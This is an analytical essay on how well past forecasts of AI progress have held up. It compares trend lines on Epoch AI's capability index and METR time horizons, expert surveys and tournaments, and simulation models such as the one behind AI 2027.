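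The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a small backtest of three of the curves. Twelve models set a new ECI record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and October 2025, and seven of them were reasoning models. Six more set records by June 2026. Fitting each curve to the earlier records and forecasting the later ones gives these RMSEs, in index points:

| Curve | On the models it was fitted to | On the next six records |
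|---|---|---|
| One straight line through all 12 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Quadratic through all 12 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Straight line through the 7 reasoning models | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The quadratic fits the past data better than the single line but forecasts much worse. It bends upward to fit the jump when reasoning models arrived, then keeps getting steeper, and by June 2026 it is almost nine points too high. The single line is too low throughout. The line through the reasoning models is also too low for nearly all of the six models, but by less.

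This backtest covers only one starting date and six related models, so it can't overturn Epoch AI's broader finding that some accelerating curves did well. It also uses scores that nobody had in October 2025, because new results can change the estimates for old models. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. At the recent pace, one point equals nearly a month of progress.

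### Forecasting from September 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the frontier of their capability index up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning model, and extended it for a year. They considered this the worst possible moment to test a straight line. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

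A small miss over one year is a good result for a two-parameter line, but an error in the slope makes the forecast worse every year. Using all their data, Ho and colleagues estimate that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before a break in 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. A forecast that kept the older slope would fall behind by about a third of a unit each year. After three years it would be about one unit too low, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

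Ho and colleagues built a detector that could help a forecaster notice such a change quickly and switch to a new line. It fits two joined lines and raises an alarm if the later one is at least twice as steep. On simulated data in which progress doubled in speed, it usually raised the alarm within two to three months. Noisier data delayed the alarm considerably.

When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the detector still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If progress accelerated in one period out of five and the detector caught every case, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the detector as a prompt for further investigation.

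On the real data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the detector's alarm threshold. The detector placed the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the ECI also put the break in April and found a 90% acceleration. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October.

The April date may be early because of the method. When Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher on the day the first reasoning model came out, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Two joined lines can't jump, so they can only approximate that gap by starting to rise early. A forecaster who took April literally might look for a cause in the wrong months.

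### METR's time horizon

Time horizons, unlike benchmark scores, have no fixed ceiling. Kwa and colleagues estimated each AI model's horizon by fitting

chance of success = σ(β · log₂(h / t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for a task and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. It then completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. If a user needs it to succeed 80% of the time, the limit is about 12 minutes.

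Their original trend, a doubling about every seven months, covered models from 2019 to early 2025. The doubling was already getting faster by the end of that period. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. More recent estimates are between three and a half and four months.

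In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, describes a January 2026 forecast that shows how much the choice of slope matters (Cotra, 2026). The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, while a doubling time of three and a half months would have implied nearly 70. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

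By early March, METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That model came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The trend of doubling every seven months would have predicted about six hours by then, and doubling every three and a half months about eight. Cotra concluded that the January forecast was much too conservative.

The measurement can't show which trend predicted better, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and included both trends. The test had too few long tasks to distinguish between the strongest models. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

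The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

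Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The forecast growth rate stays the same, but the forecast date for AI managing month-long tasks shifts. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so it shifts that date by about four months at the recent pace. The slope could also be wrong if METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical worker. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

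Equal multiples of time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, without assuming the shape of that relationship. Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

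This more flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line. There were enough results to estimate its extra parameters, which is rarely true of the trend across frontier models. If anything, Fithian's finding makes the recent growth look more impressive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about 50 minutes in early 2025, so frontier models have since advanced through the range where longer tasks really are harder.

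### The trends in late 2026

In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When it launched the index, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. By that estimate, the time horizon doubled about every four months for reasoning models and every ten months for the others. The faster rate matches METR's recent trend well.

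By the end of August the trend line had reached 165 points, while the record in those data was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set on June 9. That gap alone isn't evidence of a slowdown, because the line runs through record-setting models and the record doesn't change between them. More than three months had also passed between the records of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Extending the line to December 3, 2026 gives 168.8, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next model to set a record. The interval allows for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for another change like the one in 2024. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the top two places on the index by December 3.

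*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of capability tests that METR released on November 20, which added much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

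Epoch AI warned in April that the three measures on which it found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Hong's tests fit this pattern, since six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. A line through the ECI could therefore predict the next ECI score accurately and still be a poor guide to when models will do such work well.

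### Adding compute to the trend

Extrapolating time horizons from release date alone assumes that compute will keep growing at its past rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead made the time horizon depend on compute growth. They found that compute and time horizons had both grown about three- to fourfold a year. If horizons rise in proportion to compute, a slowdown in compute growth to 1.5-fold a year would lengthen their doubling time from about seven months to 20, while a trend line fitted to release date would still predict seven.

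In 2024 and 2025, horizons grew about tenfold a year without a similar acceleration in compute, so the two no longer grew at the same rate. Forecasts based on the earlier relationship between compute and horizons would have been too low, as would forecasts that extended the earlier trend over time. The earlier match in growth rates did not establish that compute growth caused horizon growth.

Ho and colleagues found a way to estimate the effect of compute separately from date. They compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, where the training recipe hardly changes, and used the result to divide up growth at the frontier:

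capability gain per year = k · ln(yearly growth factor of compute) + gain from better algorithms

The average k across three families was 0.168, so better algorithms account for about 0.3 units a year. If compute stopped growing, progress on their index would slow from 0.55 units a year to about 0.3. By their conversion, time-horizon growth would drop from 7.6-fold a year to threefold.

The estimate of k rests on only four models in each family and ranges from 0.12 in Llama 3.1 to 0.20 in Llama 2. Given that uncertainty, progress at constant compute could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which would multiply time horizons by 1.4 to 6 each year. Even the lower figure may be too high if developers need more compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

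Adding compute in this way helps only forecasters who have a reason to expect compute growth to slow, such as limits on money, chips or electricity. They can predict the direction of the change with some confidence, but the data from these three families leave its size very uncertain.

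## Surveys and tournaments: how expert judgement has scored

Expert judgement can draw on any number of variables, including rumours about unreleased models and the habits of particular companies. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow can lower a forecast without writing an equation for how much compute matters. Forecasters rarely state how much weight they give each variable, so others usually can't count the variables in a judgement or test it for overfitting.

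Nobody can backtest expert judgement, because a forecaster in 2026 can't forget what happened in 2024. The evidence has to come from forecasts that people recorded in advance. These forecasts avoid the hindsight that weakens backtests of curves, but there are few such records, and most cover only a handful of related questions.

### Early contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to predict the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, one of the four benchmarks.

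Forecasters predicted that the record scores in June 2022 would be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported actual records of 50.3% and about 68%, both far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

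The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on a single day. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high. The forecasters had expected models to pass 50% by 2025, which was about three years too late.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may explain part of the failure. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

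The second year went better. Steinhardt registered personal forecasts in July 2022, and a year later both outcomes were near the middle of the predicted ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranks the public forecasting site Metaculus about level with those forecasts and Hypermind last. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%, but Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

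Steinhardt's MATH forecast is a rare case in which a forecaster wrote down the variables. It drew partly on overall trends and partly on a list of possible improvements, including a larger model and better step-by-step reasoning. Together, these improvements seemed likely to add about 14 points; the actual gain was about 18, to 69.6%. The list left out the extra text on which developers train larger models, which made the estimate too low, and the chance that the next record-setting model would have less mathematical training than Minerva, which made it too high. The total was fairly close partly because these omissions offset each other, and two questions are too few to show whether that would happen again.

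A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the first 38 of its 172 questions. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

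| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes are closer to one or two surprises than to four, since whatever made models better at MATH also helped them at the olympiad. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million.

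The gap between the groups may be partly due to news rather than skill. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva came out around the time they were answering, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about it sooner. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round.

Across all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it showed no advantage over extending the trend. These results are weaker evidence for few-variable models than they appear, because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules work well. MATH scores, by contrast, rose so fast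 that a forecast of no change made just before Minerva would have been more than 60 points too low a year later.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024 people had seen several such surprises. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media to make predictions for 2025. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was far more focused on rapid AI progress than the general forecasters of 2021.

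Epoch AI published their median forecasts for five benchmarks alongside the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After OpenAI announced o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
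| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts had an RMSE of 12 points. Assuming no progress after o3 would have given an RMSE of 35 points. The OSWorld comparison is rough because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because the overall median depended on the mix of early and late respondents. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the model's score on the benchmark was about twelve times the previous record. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

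Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about a third did. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained the result, so on average these respondents judged their uncertainty well. But there were only five outcomes, and the same people could easily have looked overconfident in a different year.

A few dozen people explained their forecasts in writing, which gives some idea of which considerations helped. On Cybench, many reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending past scores. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny. Both arguments lowered their forecasts, and the median forecast did worst on Cybench. Company incentives are a reasonable variable to consider, but the respondents had no past cases from which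 to estimate their effect.

On SWE-bench Verified, extra considerations pushed forecasts up. Respondents argued that programming suits reasoning models, that companies tune their models for this benchmark, and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks all of these arguments were broadly right, but the median forecast was still seven points too high. They were reasons to expect a large gain, but they didn't indicate how large.

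People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later (p = 0.39).

The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure, which can evidently distort a judgement as much as a formula. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and removed roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold when many respondents had assumed two- or threefold.

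### A formula and a crowd on the same questions

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on three of the survey's benchmarks for January 2026. They used release date to predict Elo ratings, then used those ratings to predict scores. This allows a direct comparison between a formula with one input and people who could use any information. Forecast errors are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Formula, simple setup | Formula, best public setup | Survey median | Outcome |
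|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% (−27) | 87% (+6) | 88% (+7) | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% (−27) | 66% (−16) | 62% (−20) | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (−0.40) | – | 1.1 (−0.03) | 1.13 |

The outcomes are the best published scores, so the survey should be compared with the formula's forecasts for the best public setup. The formula was slightly more accurate on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the margins mean little. The Cybench result comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had managed to reimplement. The formula and the survey differed by four points, equivalent to fewer than two of those tasks, and both were too low by similar and much larger amounts.

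On RE-Bench, where 0 is the score of the starting code given to a model and 1 that of a strong human solution, the survey did far better than the formula used by Pimpale and colleagues. They had results from only eight models, and METR had put little effort into improving those models' performance, so they could not forecast scores for a better setup. They warned that their forecast of 0.73 might be too low. Their formula predicted a score of 1 around December 2026, but a model passed that score about a year earlier. Survey respondents could allow for better tools and reasoning models without needing data on either.

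The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

The two methods didn't have the same information either. Many respondents answered in December 2024, while Pimpale and colleagues published their formula early in 2025. This gave the formula a small advantage in time, although they had fitted it almost entirely to models from before reasoning training. Each method made only one forecast per benchmark, and three related benchmarks are too few to establish which method is better. Dropping RE-Bench would reverse the ranking.

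The methods also differ less than they appear to, because many respondents extrapolated trends themselves. On RE-Bench, people who forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast higher scores more often relied on specific arguments, for example that companies would train for such tasks. Some of their forecasts exceeded 1.82, the highest average score thought possible on the seven tasks. Those who forecast scores below 0.9 gave little reasoning.

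The outcome fell within the range of forecasts from respondents who followed trends. These respondents didn't all use the same trend, and Epoch AI often couldn't tell which data they had in mind. The survey's median was to some extent an average of many informal trend lines, adjusted for news. Averaging cancels some of the errors that remain in a single fitted line, so a crowd may forecast well even if its members use no more variables than the formula.

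### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, despite overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On January 14, 2026, Cotra published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, explaining them in enough detail to show how they relate to simple trends.

In one forecast, the median for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026 was 169. When the forecast was made, the record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so 169 almost exactly continues the trend. The forecast looks close so far, because Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models had reached almost the same value by early December.

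Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. By March 5, Cotra thought this was far too low. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for December was over 100 hours.

That revision also considered something no fitted trend included, which is that a month-long project divides into parts much more easily than a one-hour task. Cotra argued that if AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan a much larger project while others carry out the parts. Time horizons would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

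The result so far lies between the two forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that equals the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and is less than half the March figure. The final number could be higher, because METR has changed its tasks since January and newer models have come out since GPT-6 Astra. But the doubling time is steady, so there is no sign yet of the faster growth that would follow from Cotra's argument.

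Cotra also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten specific tasks by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In August, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged that models had clearly met two of the easier milestones, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, and had probably met a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder five, one had been met at least in spirit, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but no AI had organised a wedding.

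Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. The stated probabilities implied about four easy successes and one hard one by December, and the August count was already close to that, but the final totals may still match the probabilities well.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Individual forecasters like Cotra may be unusually good or just lucky. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a broader record, with regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so access to many variables evidently doesn't lead experts to the same answer.

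In a round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panellists predicted the longest task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

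The experts' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 31, implies one doubling about every seven months. Whatever they took into account, their median matched a straight line with METR's original slope. Doubling every 3.6 months from the same starting point would have given about 7.5 hours. The choice between these two slopes for a single input mattered far more here than any other variable the experts might have considered.

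Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, describes a similar mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when on a logistic curve it is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both errors concern the slope and shape of a curve in one variable.

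Most of the panel's forecasts were far too low. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists predicted. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 at least six months before Todd joined the panel. Two groups who follow AI can evidently differ by more than the formula and the survey did in the earlier comparison.

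The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, only the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%.

Mathematical research was even harder to forecast, because there was no trend to extend. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize) in about 2054. The median expert on the panel later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven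 in September 2026.

A formula would have had the same difficulty that forecasters have with emergent abilities, because no earlier model had solved any of these problems. Rising FrontierMath scores were the obvious warning, but Todd discounted them, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. This extra variable was plausible, but it made the forecast worse.

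Some of this record overstates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress, because scoring forecasts early finds mostly underestimates. A forecast for December 2026 is proved too low as soon as a model passes it, but it can't be proved too high until December. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies may yet prove too high. So far, the best-known forecast that ran ahead of events is the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that its measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Still, early scoring can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

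### Questions that close at the end of 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* set a closing date of January 25, and nobody can score the answers until the year ends. Two of its questions also have prediction markets on Manifold, where traders bet play money. The market odds are separate from the survey's results and traders can keep updating them, but they show what another group believed a few months into the year.

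In March 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the median between 3.5 and 4 months and gave only a 5% chance to anything longer than seven. Faisal reports 3.6 months, which is within that range. The traders therefore had the recent trend about right a month before the expert panel gave forecasts that matched the old trend.

Traders expected a higher score on the capabilities index than the trend implied. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put the chance of a record of at least 170 at about 73%. The trend line through reasoning models reaches 170 only at the end of December. If the final record is well above 170, the traders will have had information that a forecast based only on the date missed.

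## Simulation models of AI progress with many parameters

If AI takes over AI research, better models will speed up the work that produces still better ones. A trend line fitted to years when this hardly happened can't include the effect, so some forecasters simulate the causes of progress instead.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index means more research labour, which means more total research effort, which leads to a higher score. If the index rises by 15 points a year at first and every 15 points make research 1.5 times as fast, the first 15 points take ten months, the next 15 take six and a half, and the third 15 take four and a half. On a straight-line trend at the starting pace, each would take a year.

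Any link in the chain can also be weak. Extra labour adds little if experiments have to wait for chips, and extra effort adds little if the easy ideas are gone. Each link needs at least one number to describe its strength, so these models soon have many parameters.

### The model behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. They supported it with a simulation of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

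The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, and in the median case the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The coder arrives soon after the horizon passes a threshold, which one forecaster, Eli Lifland, set at 10 years of work and another set at 1.5 months. In roughly 40% of the simulation's runs the doubling time stayed constant. In about as many, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which gives

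horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.6

where t is in months. After 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the horizon is infinite. The simulation then brought all the dates forward to allow for AI speeding up research.

The second method, which the forecasters preferred, starts from the date when AI reaches the level of the best human on RE-Bench. It then adds time for the horizon to grow and for AI to close several further gaps between benchmark tasks and real engineering.

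### An assumed curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that the forecasters had assumed the shape of the growth curve and that the result depended heavily on it. The median values give these waiting times, in months, before any speed-up of research:

| Threshold for a superhuman coder | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
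|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve they are only eight months apart. The starting point also has little effect on the arrival date. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date was still mid-2026. Yet the forecasters had entered the 10% as a fixed number with no uncertainty.

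Past data couldn't determine the shape of the growth curve. titotal closely fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal argued that 11 points are too few to justify a model with six, nine or fourteen parameters.

Another year of data has hardly helped to distinguish the two curves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. From that starting point, the constant doubling time implies a horizon of 2.0 hours by April 2026, and the accelerating curve implies 2.6 hours. METR's figure for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released that month, was 3.1 hours. Both curves are too low, and the gap between them is small compared with the error in such measurements.

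The critique found a different problem in the second method. The write-up showed an S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster, and those ranges didn't match the fit. The S-curve also depended on an assumed ceiling of 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached, which implied that AI would never match the best human.

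### The reply

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several errors. When titotal ran the model's speed-up equation backwards, the result implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the effect of AI tools on algorithmic progress at only 3 to 30%. The team traced this largely to a bug, and fixing it made the median arrival date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together, including some from a second critic, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

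Bias-variance theory doesn't cover this kind of error. A trend line has so little code that a mistake is easy to spot, but in a long simulation a mistake can shift the answer by years without making it look strange. The reply also cites an earlier model by Davidson, in which correcting one error moved the median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

The team agrees that many curves fit the past but defends the accelerating one, and now thinks it deserved more than its 45% weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. To reach that with finite compute, the doublings must eventually speed up. This is a reasonable argument for acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or why each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 2%.

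They also argue that nobody can avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to start law school is already implicitly making a guess about how soon AI will change the profession. The team thinks intuition with a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

### Thirty-three parameters and one that dominates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model. The new model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The central quantity is effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doubling the software's efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding, which speeds up research. The model treats research taste, the skill of choosing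 good experiments, separately, which adds about six parameters but lets the forecasters simulate what happens after coding is automated.

The original version of the new model still used time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It kept the old model's most troublesome assumption, which is about whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Thomas Kwa of METR found that the parameter controlling this could move the coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

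Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter well, because time horizon is too poorly defined. Later measurements support this doubt. Compared with METR's tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on random tasks from inside AI companies. Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap for company work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the horizons implied by models' scores on the capabilities index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

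### Kwa's model with eight parameters

In February 2026 Kwa published a smaller model that leaves out time horizons and research taste. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (ln(C · S) − ln E))

The first equation describes how fast software efficiency, S, improves. L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those gets L/(1 − f) of labour. That is twice as much as with no AI when f is 50%, and ten times as much when f is 90%. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and compute. If α is 0.2, ten times the labour per task multiplies output by only 1.6.

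The last term represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by S shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to S^−β. If β is 0.5, software that is a hundred times as efficient improves at a tenth of the rate with the same research output, so research output must grow tenfold to keep the rate constant.

The second equation calculates the share of tasks AI can automate from effective compute, C · S. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. For the share to rise from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the factor is between 4.5 and 67.

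Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Kwa deliberately makes some assumptions that slow the predicted progress. For example, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and AI can't make up for a task it can't do by doing more of another.

The median date for more than 99% automation of AI research and development is 2032. A rough calculation without the first equation gives a similar date. At the stated growth rates, effective compute rises 13-fold a year. With the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute, which takes 5.7 years and gives a date of autumn 2031. The feedback loop, harder ideas and slower compute growth therefore change the date by only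 about a year on balance. Changing v alone moves the rough date from the start of 2029 to spring 2034.

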